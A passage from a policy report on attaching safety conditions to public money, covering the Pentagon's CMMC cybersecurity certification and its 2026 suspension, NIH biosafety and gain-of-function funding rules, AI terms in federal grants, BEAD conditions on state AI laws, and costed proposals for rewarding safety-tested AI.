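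The requirements often flow down to suppliers that don't need them. Industry groups told the Pentagon in 2026 that officials mark protected information inconsistently, so main contractors apply the full requirements to suppliers that may never see any, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record kept by a compliance software company. For example, a shop that makes steel brackets might have to secure its whole network because the main contractor sent it the complete drawing package instead of only the page with the bracket. An AI scheme could create the same problem if it required tests for "high-risk" systems without clearly defining the term.

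### What self-assessment missed

At first, contractors accepted the 110 requirements by signing a contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked whether they complied. The Secretary of Defense asked for an audit after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million for its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). The auditors could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to a summary by the defence trade association NDIA, *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). GAO says the audit found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements.

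Nine firms are far too few to estimate a compliance rate for an industry of about 200,000 companies. But these firms had sizeable contracts, and smaller ones with no security staff are unlikely to have done better.

In late 2020 the Pentagon began requiring contractors to score their own compliance with cybersecurity requirements and submit the result. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, so the lowest possible score is minus 203. This made claims of compliance more specific, but firms still assessed themselves. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was minus 142. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the resulting case.

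A contractor may report a wrong score in good faith, because some of the requirements are technical and a small firm may believe its IT supplier has dealt with them. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys, published in August 2026, which found that contractors had become more confident about their compliance but their ability to prove it had not kept up. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which ran the surveys, both sell compliance products or services, so they benefit when contractors doubt their compliance.

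### The certification programme

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020, simplified in 2021 after complaints about cost, and wrote into regulation in 2024. Most contractors already had to meet CMMC's security requirements while carrying out a contract, but the programme made them prove their compliance before they could win one.

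| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | A private assessment firm if the information is defence-related, otherwise the firm itself, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessment centre, every three years |

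At every level, the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies. The level depends on the information the firm handles, not the firm's size, so a five-person supplier with missile drawings faces the same 110 requirements as Lockheed Martin.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the levels in phases:

| Start | What new contracts could require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
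| 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 | Suspended on 13 July 2026 |
| November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended on 13 July 2026 |

The suspension lasts until further notice, and officials must remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). In the meantime, the Department of War says in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". The 110 requirements and the reporting duty still apply in full.

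A task force had 60 days to review the programme. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that it received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half supported the suspension. In July, officials had not ruled out cancelling the programme. By 27 October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

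### Two estimates of the cost

When the Pentagon issued its 2024 rule, it estimated what a firm would spend on each assessment and the yearly affirmations that go with it:

| Assessment | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessment | $104,670 | $117,768 |

The US Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms' interests, gives much higher figures. SBA (2026) estimates that total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

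The gap probably exists mainly because the Pentagon left out the cost of the security work, arguing that contractors had been obliged to do it since 2017 and that the new programme therefore did not cause the expense. The SBA's "total" presumably includes it. On this reading, a firm that had already done the work would face something like the Pentagon's figure, while a firm that had signed contracts without doing it would face something closer to the SBA's. Much of the cost that drew complaints in 2026 would then come from requirements the firms had already accepted.

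The SBA's figures also suggest that the suspension saves small firms less than the headline number. A firm that assesses itself still has to spend $388,600, about 65 percent of the full amount. The outside check adds $205,200 by the SBA's figures and $67,474 by the Pentagon's.

Suppose a small manufacturer makes $100,000 a year in profit from defence work before any security costs, or $300,000 over the three years that a certificate lasts. If it already meets the standard, it keeps $195,330 after paying $104,670 for an outside assessment, so it stays. If it has to start from nothing and the SBA's estimate is right, it would lose $293,800 and should leave. It would still lose $88,600 if it assessed itself honestly instead. The suspension therefore keeps this manufacturer in defence work only if the firm spreads the security spending over more years or other customers, or skips some requirements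 without being caught.

The $593,800 figure is probably nearer to the top of the range than to the average. If all 120,000 small firms that the SBA counts paid that much every three years, the total would be about $24 billion a year. But Davies put the cost to small and medium-sized businesses at more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

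A Senate defence bill would create grants of up to $100,000 to help small firms pay for Level 2 assessments, with a total budget of $50 million, enough for 500 firms at the maximum award (Secureframe describes the provision). The bill stalled in a procedural vote in July 2026. The Pentagon already offers free advice and training to help firms prepare through Project Spectrum, in which 21,535 companies were taking part by July 2025, but firms must still pay the assessor.

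### About 100 assessment firms

Davies said the suspension was partly due to a shortage of approved assessors, with about 100 for the more than 100,000 companies that needed outside assessments.

The comparison exaggerates a real shortage. The 100 "assessors" are assessment firms, each of which can employ many people. GAO counted 92 firms and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025. The number of companies is also probably too high. The Pentagon expected 35 percent of the defence industry to need an outside assessment, which would be about 70,000 of 200,000 companies. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number needing Level 2 at around 80,000. The SBA's larger count seems to include firms that could assess themselves.

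Not all of these companies needed a certificate by November 2026, either. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessment firms, had pointed out in June that the requirement could start to appear in new contracts in November. Existing contracts would not change midway, so demand would have built up over several years.

Even so, capacity fell well short of demand. By March 2026 there were 103 assessment firms, and 1,074 companies had a Level 2 certificate, about 1.5 percent of the 70,000. Assessing the rest over three years and then keeping up with renewals would require more than 23,000 assessments a year. If the 633 assessors worked in teams of three, each team would have to finish about two assessments a week, checking 110 requirements in each.

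It is less clear that the shortage caused the low number of certificates. The 103 assessment firms had issued only about ten each, which suggests that many contractors were waiting to see whether the requirement would survive. After years of delays and a redesign, they had good reason to wait. The English builders who hesitated to get certified for a six-month insulation scheme had a similar reason. While contractors wait, assessment firms have little reason to hire, so a queue forms when the contractors all book at once.

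GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had not assessed how it would cope if the private sector trained too few assessors. Officials replied that this was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement when necessary. GAO answered that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if used often, would undermine the programme. Four months later, the Pentagon in effect waived the requirement for everyone.

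New assessment firms also had to pass a Level 2 assessment by the Pentagon's own centre before they could work. In December 2025, 14 applicants were waiting for that assessment and another 14 had passed but lacked final authorisation. The requirement protects sensitive data, since assessors see their clients' weaknesses, but it meant that the private market could grow only as fast as a government office with limited staff could assess new firms. A government that wants approved AI evaluators could face the same constraint. It could avoid much of the delay by requiring outside tests only for the riskiest uses at first, and extending the requirement when the number of evaluators reached a published target.

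Assessors also have to keep up with changes to the standard. NIST published a new version in May 2024, but the Pentagon's programme still uses the old one, and the training bodies say they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams once new rules are final. AI systems change far faster than that, so if a scheme had to retrain its evaluators through formal rulemaking, its tests would be outdated most of the time.

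### Whether small suppliers are leaving

The Pentagon and the SBA both say the programme was driving small companies out of defence work. The SBA reports that many firms had left or were considering leaving, but doesn't give the number that left. Its report is based on what officials heard on a tour of manufacturers and through a hotline for complaints about regulation. The GAO treats departures as a risk, saying small firms "may decide not to participate" because of the cost.

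The claim is plausible, but people who call a complaints hotline are not a representative sample. An earlier GAO audit also found that the number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell by about 43 percent between 2011 and 2020, before anyone needed a certificate, so a departure in 2026 could have many causes. Researchers could separate them by comparing small suppliers that hold protected information with similar ones that don't, before and after November 2025.

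However, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most defence companies in a survey by Redspin, which performs these assessments, already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the suspension. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most, and the survey would have missed those that had already left defence work.

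Large contractors also have their own reasons to want certificates. In April 2026 a missile division of L3Harris told suppliers handling protected information that, where its Pentagon contract required certification, they had to prove by 30 July that they were certified or lose their place on the programme. Lockheed Martin instead lets suppliers that report a Level 2 assessment, including a self-assessment, skip a risk questionnaire and automatically receive its best rating. After the suspension, Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their buyer before cancelling an outside assessment. A certificate can therefore keep some of its value after the government stops requiring it, because the main contractor also suffers if a supplier leaks its designs. A large software company that resells other firms' AI models might come to want test certificates for the same reason.

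### Enforcement under the False Claims Act

With outside checks suspended, the main threat to a contractor that overstates its security is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The government argues that a contractor makes a false claim if it sends an invoice while knowing it has not met the contract's cybersecurity terms. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a firm that avoids checking its compliance can still be liable.

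In June 2026 LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations about two Navy contracts. According to Secureframe's summary, from May 2021 to March 2025 the company allegedly failed to put in place security measures whose absence could let an attacker take sensitive defence information. The Pentagon's assessment centre scored it at minus 170, which means it lost 280 of the 313 points a company can lose, or 89 percent. The settlement did not establish liability.

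The $507,144 payment was about 1.3 times the $388,600 that the SBA estimates a small self-assessing firm spends on compliance. A firm that cares only about money would spend that much to avoid the payment only if its chance of getting caught exceeded 77 percent. At a more realistic 5 percent, the expected payment is about $25,000. Legal fees and the possible loss of future contracts make cheating less attractive than this calculation suggests, and a larger contractor could owe much more. But on these numbers, the Act alone gives a small firm only a weak reason to comply.

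A better chance of detection would deter contractors more than a larger penalty, since a small firm that owes several million dollars may go bankrupt. The case against eClinicalWorks, the health records vendor, depended on a whistleblower. The Justice Department named no whistleblower in LOGZONE's case, and the score came from a government assessment. The Pentagon could assess a random sample of self-scored contractors each year, which would need far fewer assessors than certifying all of them. The "select" government assessments it has promised could become such a system if it chooses enough firms and they cannot predict who will be next.

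### The civilian attestation for software

Civilian agencies tried a less demanding condition. In 2022 OMB, the White House's budget office, told agencies to use software only if its producer signed a statement that it followed federal guidance on secure development. The standard form had companies attest, for example, that they built their software in a protected environment and checked it for known vulnerabilities. Agencies began collecting the forms in 2024. A producer that could not attest to every item could submit a plan for fixing the gaps.

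President Biden ordered officials in January 2025 to develop a rule requiring suppliers to send evidence with their statements, so that a federal agency could check them. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. OMB withdrew the requirement for the statements altogether in January 2026, arguing that the process was unproven and burdensome and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said the policy had discouraged agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form.

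OMB had a point, since nobody had shown that the signed forms made software safer, but the government had dropped the checks that might have provided some evidence. Leaving the decision to agencies could also raise suppliers' costs if agencies ask the same company for different documents. The withdrawal suggests that low cost is not enough to make a light condition last. Self-attestation cost suppliers much less than an outside assessment would have, but it still lost political support because it was seen as paperwork.

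In June 2026 the government re-proposed a rule that would extend security and incident-reporting duties to nearly every federal contractor holding controlled unclassified information. Contractors would have 72 hours to report an incident, up from eight hours in the January 2025 version, and would attest to their own compliance without outside assessment. Experience with defence contracts suggests that many of these attestations will be wrong unless agencies audit some of them.

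### Whether breaches fell

Nobody appears to have measured whether these conditions reduced breaches. The 248 incidents reported between 2015 and 2018 come to about six a month, which seems low for such a large industry under attack from foreign governments. Many contractors may have missed intrusions or failed to report them. A company that keeps no record of who opens its files, for example, may report no incidents because it missed them. Any rise in reports after 2017 could reflect more attacks or better detection.

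A report can also leave the damage uncertain. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for Patriot missiles and other weapons, disclosed that an attacker had got into an employee's email account after a phishing attack and could have read engineering documents. IEH said it had found no evidence that anyone took data, but this is reassuring only if its records would have shown a theft.

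Testing the defences directly would be more useful. The National Security Agency offers contractors free automated tests that simulate hacking, and more than 500 were using them in August 2025. If the Pentagon ran these tests on random samples of certified and self-assessed companies of similar size, it could compare how often the simulated attacks succeeded in each group. The comparison would be imperfect, because the certified firms might have been more careful even before certification, but it would give the task force a better basis for deciding whether the outside assessments are worth their cost.

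## Safety and AI conditions in US federal grants

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, wrote safety rules for genetic engineering and made them a condition of its grants. Federal grants that pay for AI almost never carry comparable terms. Courts give the government broad discretion to set such terms, as long as applicants know about them before accepting the money.

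### How the biosafety rules work

The NIH rules cover synthetic DNA and recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. For example, a laboratory that puts the human insulin gene into bacteria is working with recombinant DNA. Under the current guidelines, an institution that gets any NIH support for such research must follow the rules in all of it, "irrespective of the source of funding" (NIH, 2024). If a university has one such grant, a similar project there that a drug company funds must also comply. NIH (2002) reminded institutions of this requirement.

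The broad scope closes a loophole that a condition on a single project would leave open. A university can't avoid the biosafety rules by paying for a risky experiment from a different account, the way drivers avoided the sourcing rules for electric cars by leasing. The broad scope also makes sense for safety, since a germ that escapes from a privately funded experiment can infect the same people as one from a federally funded experiment.

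Each institution must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee with at least five members, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the committee reviews experiments to make sure that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to publish the committee's minutes. For some riskier experiments, the scientist also needs NIH's approval.

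Reviewers start from the risk group of the organism involved:

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None known | Not needed | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Dengue virus |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | Sometimes available | Yellow fever virus |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Usually unavailable | Ebola virus |

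They then choose a containment level, also from 1 to 4, based on what the scientists plan to do. Growing dengue virus in a dish requires level 2, but injecting it into animals requires a higher level. An AI scheme could similarly grade its conditions by how the AI will be used.

Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. They must report immediately if someone has clearly been exposed to an organism at level 2, or may have been exposed to one at level 3 or 4, according to a comparison of old and new rules by NIH (2026).

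If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research there. It can also require the institution to get NIH's advance approval for every such project. This milder penalty doesn't shut down anyone's work, so the threat is more believable. Because one laboratory's carelessness can lead to other laboratories losing their grants, the institution has a strong reason to supervise each one.

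NIH can ask for this much because its grants are so large. If a university gets $40 million a year for recombinant DNA research and spends $1 million on its committee and safety staff, the condition costs it 2.5 percent of the money. A company with a single $300,000 grant that pays $60,000 for an outside committee gives up 20 percent, and might prefer to find the money elsewhere. A hospital would be foolish to accept tests on all its AI systems in return for a $20,000 software voucher.

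### What is known about accidents and private laboratories

There is little good evidence on whether the condition has made laboratories safer. Institutions can currently report incidents in any format, and outsiders have to request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, so even counting accidents is difficult. A low count may also mean that staff are not reporting accidents, as with defence contractors' cyber incidents.

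The effect on research is almost as hard to measure. Genetic engineering has grown into a major industry since 1976, so the rules didn't stop it. But no comparison group of laboratories received the same money without the rules, and some projects may have suffered long delays. NIH now thinks the rules burden low-risk work too heavily.

A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the current rules on genetic engineering and extend them to all biological hazards that could harm people, including natural germs. One committee member, or a small group, could approve many low-risk experiments without a full meeting. The policy would apply to any institution that receives any NIH funding.

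Institutions would have 24 hours to notify NIH of a serious incident and 30 days to send a full report. They would have to use a standard form and post every report online, including reports of animal bites and other minor incidents that NIH does not need to see. The public could then compare institutions, but staff might be less willing to report mistakes. The draft partly addresses this by creating a separate national centre where institutions could report near-misses confidentially. NIH promises not to use these reports against an institution unless a germ escaped or someone caught an infection. The centre could also produce some of the missing evidence.

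Comments on the draft closed on 19 October. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy that autumn, and it would take effect six months later.

Neither the current rules nor the draft binds a private laboratory that takes no NIH money, though such a laboratory can comply voluntarily. Separate federal regulations cover everyone who possesses certain especially dangerous germs and toxins, so the grant condition isn't the public's only protection from those. No similar federal law supplements the conditions on AI grants.

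### The 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, goes beyond safety rules and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on pathogens. It defines this as research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist medical treatment. Work that might lead to such an outcome can still get funding if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the definition.

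Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets either description, and their institution must certify the answer. Each year, the panel may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the negative answers. If it audits the full 25 percent, this would be a much stronger check on self-attestation than the British one, which required certification bodies to inspect as few as 3 percent of an insulation installer's jobs.

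A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report it, both the scientist and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Awards will also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, the law used against defence contractors that overstated their cybersecurity.

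The definition that determines which research faces these penalties is vague. Even some scientists who support tighter rules fear that the wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could block research needed to prepare for outbreaks, and would prefer investment in safer facilities and training.

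Suppose a scientist with $600,000 a year in federal grants sees a 5 percent chance of misjudging the definition and getting a five-year ban. The expected loss is $150,000, which could lead the scientist to drop a useful study of drug resistance. The policy replaced an approach based on lists, which are easier to follow but can miss new dangers. Anyone writing an AI condition would also have to choose between naming specific uses and describing the harm to avoid.

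Agencies had until mid-November to publish guidance. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until agencies publish it and the panel is in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The policy also applies to some privately funded work. An institution that gets federal life-science money must report each year any such research it does with other funds. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation.

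Purely computational research, including research that uses software to design new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

### What grant notices ask about AI

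In 2023 the Washington Post reported that public housing officials had bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants and used them to watch tenants. Some used facial recognition, or searched the video for lease violations that could justify eviction. Members of Congress asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development to intervene, but its grant terms did not prohibit any of this. The department could only ban automated surveillance in future grants.

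In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) investigated how often agencies set terms on AI in advance. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity, the documents that announce a grant competition and its rules, from a federal website. The notices dated from 2009 to 2024, and none came from defence or intelligence agencies. They searched the notices for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "generative AI", and found 633 matches. After reading these and removing irrelevant ones, they had 407 notices, about 1 percent of the total.

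| What the notice did | Notices |
|---|---|
| Funded research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggested AI as a way to reach the grant's goals | 109 |
| Funded education or training in AI | 108 |
| Funded an AI tool as a main result | 60 |
| Encouraged partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 explicitly limited AI or required disclosures about it. For example, the Department of Energy asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. The Library of Congress banned generative AI for producing teaching materials but allowed it for spellchecking. In a water-pollution programme, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. The State Department restricted AI projects in one programme partly because it had nobody who could evaluate them.

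In a 2018 competition for AI tools to combat human trafficking, the National Institute of Justice required recipients to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. This was the closest any of the nine came to an evaluation requirement, and none had anything like NIH's duty to report accidents.

Bateyko and Levy found that 25 of the other notices were in areas similar to those that the White House budget office, OMB, treats as high-impact when agencies use AI themselves. One sought tools to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. OMB's testing rules exempt grants, so they don't require a county that buys such a tool with a federal grant to test it.

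The dataset has large gaps because agencies don't have to upload the full text of their notices. It contains none from NIH or the National Science Foundation, two of the largest research funders. The keywords also miss notices that use only terms such as "big data". An agency may apply general rules on privacy or civil rights that limit AI without mentioning it. The true number of AI conditions is therefore probably higher than nine, but the study is good evidence that they were rare.

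The study doesn't show whether such grant conditions reduce uptake, because the researchers did not count applications. A comparison would probably have revealed little anyway, since there were only nine examples and most were quite different from one another. AI safety conditions were rare because agencies had hardly tried them, so their rarity isn't evidence that applicants would refuse them.

### The proposal for AI terms in competitive grants

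The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* proposes to fill this gap in competitive grants, where agencies choose the winners and have more freedom to set terms. Applicants would disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail for high-risk uses. OMB could add a pre-award risk assessment to its government-wide grant rules. Agencies would put AI experts on review panels, monitor systems after the award and collect incident reports. Recipients that repeatedly broke the terms could face clawbacks or exclusion from future grants, but would have a procedure for disputing the penalty.

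The Federation, a policy research group, recognises that heavy requirements could put off qualified applicants or delay projects. It proposes asking for little about routine uses and offering help to less established developers. This seems right for a researcher who uses AI to tidy up a spreadsheet, but it is less helpful for a small police department that wants facial recognition, which is high-risk whatever the department's size. It would help more if the funding agency paid for a shared evaluation, because many departments could rely on one test of the same product.

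Enforcement is a bigger problem. Agencies mostly audit for fraud and accounting errors, and they almost never withhold money when a recipient breaks a grant's substantive terms. The Justice Department had already made its predictive-policing grants conditional on compliance with civil rights law, but senators found that it had not checked whether recipients' AI complied. Adding an AI clause to such a grant would achieve little unless someone at the agency had the time and knowledge to check compliance.

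Some critics think agencies overstep when they add requirements that Congress did not write into the law. Others reply that Congress delegates these choices on purpose because it cannot foresee every use of a grant. A condition that Congress approved would be easier to defend in court and harder for the next administration to remove, but would take longer to adopt.

A university or large hospital could have a local committee, modeled on those used for biosafety, review risky AI projects, while the funding agency inspects some of the committee's decisions. The committee would know more than a distant official about how people would use the AI system. But it would have some reason to approve projects that bring in money, so it would need outside members and random audits.

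### The constitutional limits

The Supreme Court set out the main tests for conditions on federal money in South Dakota v. Dole (1987). Congress had told states to raise their drinking age to 21 or lose 5 percent of their federal highway funds. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, objected that the drinking age was a matter for the states. The Court upheld the condition because its terms were clear, so a state knew what it was accepting, and because it related to safe travel, one of the purposes of the highway money. The loss was also small enough that states had a real choice.

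In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), the Court found a condition coercive. The 2010 health care law required states to extend Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused risked losing all its existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. In Dole, the threatened loss was less than half of 1 percent of the state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head". The Court let the government withhold only the new money from states that refused the expansion.

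An AI safety condition on a grant for buying AI should pass these tests fairly easily. Testing the system relates directly to the grant's purpose, and a state that declines loses only that grant. Threatening a state's whole education budget because one school district bought an untested tutoring program would be much riskier.

The limits on coercion mainly protect states. A company or university can usually turn the money down, so it would find it harder to argue that the government coerced it. Private recipients have other protections, especially for speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A requirement to test software is very different from a requirement to profess a belief, but a condition on what a chatbot says about politics could come closer to violating speech protections.

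Bateyko and Levy point out that agencies can rarely add terms after an award, because recipients must know the terms when they accept. The housing department had this problem with the cameras. NIH partly avoids it by requiring recipients to follow the April 2024 biosafety guidelines "or latest revision". Its new draft would apply to existing grants as well as new ones once it takes effect. An AI grant could likewise refer to a testing standard that the agency updates with several months' notice. A recipient could still object if an update went far beyond what it had agreed to.

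Taking back an award can also lead to litigation. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* (Becker's Hospital Review).

### Broadband money and state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to use grant conditions against state regulation of AI. Like the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic, these conditions on public money could lead to fewer safeguards. The order applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created to bring fast internet to homes without it. Earlier in 2025 the administration rewrote the programme's rules to cut construction costs. That left more than $20 billion of the original $42.45 billion for other uses, according to POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*.

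The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this leftover money, as far as federal law allows. Officials must identify these laws, including any that make AI models alter truthful outputs or compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, according to Telecompetitor. A state that requires companies to report AI accidents could therefore lose eligibility if officials decided the rule violated free speech. Federal agencies must also consider whether they can make other competitive grants depend on states not passing such laws, or not enforcing them while the funding lasts (ISE Magazine, *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*).

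The condition looks most vulnerable on the test of relatedness. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* thought the most interesting legal question was how the government would connect the condition to the programme's purpose. Under the order, officials must explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and AI applications that need fast networks. This connection is weak, since a state law on AI in hiring, for example, doesn't prevent broadband construction.

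The coercion argument is less promising for the states. If 50 states shared $20 billion equally, each would get $400 million, which is 0.8 percent of one year's budget for a state that spends $50 billion a year. That share is much closer to the highway money in Dole than to Medicaid. But states joined the programme before anyone mentioned their AI laws, so they could argue that the government changed the terms too late.

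The earlier rewriting of the programme raised a similar problem. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) warns that awards are at high risk of legal challenge in states that had to choose recipients again under the new rules. Louisiana, for example, already had a preliminary list of recipients for about $1.36 billion when the rules changed.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs the programme, had 90 days to publish the AI condition. On 6 March 2026, just before the deadline, its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments and finalise its approach, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. Four days later, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) complained about the delay and said they feared the guidance would conflict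 with the law that created the programme.

The threat could influence states even before the government defines which state laws are onerous. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street, expected states to press for a definition, but told Fierce Network that some might choose not to fight, to get the money sooner.

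## Proposals for tying AI safety testing to public money, with a costed example

Outside the military, hardly any AI subsidies or public contracts require the system to pass a safety test. Several proposals would change that, or at least attach firmer terms to the money. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes rewarding customers who buy safety-certified AI and developers that lead on safety. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the government to buy only from developers whose models have passed a review. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a tax credit for safety research. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* would put strict terms on federal support for data centres.

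| Proposal | What the firm gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arbel's usage credit | A tax credit for AI users, for example 10 percent of the price | Buy from a vendor with a safety certificate |
| Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" | Priority in federal purchasing and other benefits for developers | Demonstrate leadership on safety |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's contract rule | The right to sell to the federal government | Pass an evaluation before release |
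| Americans for Responsible Innovation's research credit | A 25 percent tax credit for developers | Increase safety spending, publish the findings and maintain a public safety policy |
| AI Now Institute's conditions | Any federal support for data centres | Meet terms on energy, water, labour and finance |

### Rewards for certified AI

Arbel's usage credit might give businesses 10 percent off each token they buy from a certified AI provider, a token being the unit of text by which providers usually charge. A firm spending $5,000 a year with a certified provider would save $500. The provider would obtain the certificate, so its customers would not have to test anything. The certificate would cover qualities that buyers cannot easily judge, such as resistance to deliberate attacks and safeguards against misuse. Foreign providers would also need it to get the same price advantage. Arbel compares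 this with US energy-efficiency credits, which led Korean appliance makers to redesign their products.

*Racing to Safety*, a longer academic version by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, adds penalties. The government would take back tax benefits from a developer whose system later caused a significant safety failure. The credits would go to users of AI that meets standards such as those of NIST or the international standards body ISO, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft.

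That clawback could discourage reporting. Suppose a developer has received $40 million in credits and discovers that its model has been giving dangerous medical advice. If it could lose that money by admitting the failure, it has a strong reason to decide that the failure was not significant. A safer rule would take the money back only from developers that conceal failures.

Arbel's AI Safety Charter would offer developers priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. The faster clearances could be valuable, since Anthropic spent 18 months getting a security clearance. Korea already gives AI products similar purchasing priority, but suppliers have to prove only that their products use AI.

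### Testing before the government buys

Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply its contract rule only to large developers. The rule would cover companies that had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models in the previous 12 months or earned $500 million a year from AI. NIST and its AI testing centre, CAISI, would write the tests, which would cover cyberattacks and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A developer would have to complete the evaluation and get approval for release before winning a federal contract.

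The thresholds spare small suppliers the cost of compliance but also exempt some risky products. A ten-person company selling software that screens benefit claims would face no test under this rule, though errors in the software could cause thousands of people to lose their income.

The letter also recommends that reviewers step aside while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Otherwise, an official who wanted a developer to drop its usage limits could fail its next model. Suppliers would probably insist on this rule after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

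The rule's main weakness is that a developer could fail the review, give up its federal sales and release the model to everyone else. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement made up no more than 5 percent of its expected revenue, so losing federal business might not stop a developer from going ahead with a profitable release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) seems to recognise this. In September 2026 it joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in telling Senate leaders that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent.

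### A credit for safety research

The research credit is meant to address a different problem. Developers spend far more on making models capable than on making them safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing power in 2023 and disbanded the team within a year. A developer would get a 25 percent credit if it spent more on safety research than in the previous year.

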